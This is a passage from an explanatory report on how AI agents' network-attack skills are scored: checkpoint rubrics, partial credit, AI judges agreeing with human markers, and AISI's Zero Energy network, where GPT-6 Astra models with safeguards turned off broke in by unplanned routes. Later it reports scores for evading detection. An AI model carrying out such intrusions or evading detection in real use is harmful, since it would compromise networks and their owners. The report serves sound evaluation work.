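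The rubric divides each exercise into checkpoints taken from a published solution, such as identifying a service, finding a password or gaining full control. Each checkpoint is pass or fail and has equal weight within its exercise, and models can pass it with any tool that achieves the result. Each model attempted each exercise three times. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, the next best model 22% and the weakest 5%.

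A model could score 35% by doing the first third of every exercise and finishing none, so the figure isn't a solve rate. Agents did best at the early step of exploring the target, and equal weights give that step as much credit as gaining full control. Some agents broke in as an ordinary user and then searched for the flag without trying to get the administrator access they needed. Partial credit helps developers distinguish these agents from ones that never got in, though neither group finished the exercise.

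Al-Kaswan and colleagues had two people mark each of 60 runs. Agreement between the markers averaged 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then had one AI model summarise each log and another judge the summary. The best pair's agreement with the human markers was 0.72, almost as high as the agreement between humans. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement with the human markers was below zero for all four judges, probably because the summaries left out or distorted the evidence that the judges needed to give credit for checkpoints.

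The rubric also assumes that each exercise has one route to the flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no other routes in the runs they marked by hand, but they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route when an exercise has several.

### A network with no planted route

That becomes difficult when the designers don't know the routes themselves. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run, using routes the designers had not placed there. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Under a fixed list of steps, a model could have failed for finding its own way in, so full completion is the more natural score for this network.

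Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in its 12 successful runs. This is like giving the model the result of an early stage, so those runs are weaker evidence that it could complete the whole attack from the intended starting point.

A model can go from no successes to success in every completed run without a similar jump in each skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a much smaller gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of single skills. On simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. An agent that failed 6% of the time at each of 32 independent steps would finish only 14% of its attempts, though the reported scores aren't success rates for the steps of a longer attack.

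In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. Zero Energy could not reveal that weakness because, as Thesis9 notes, it had no security team watching.
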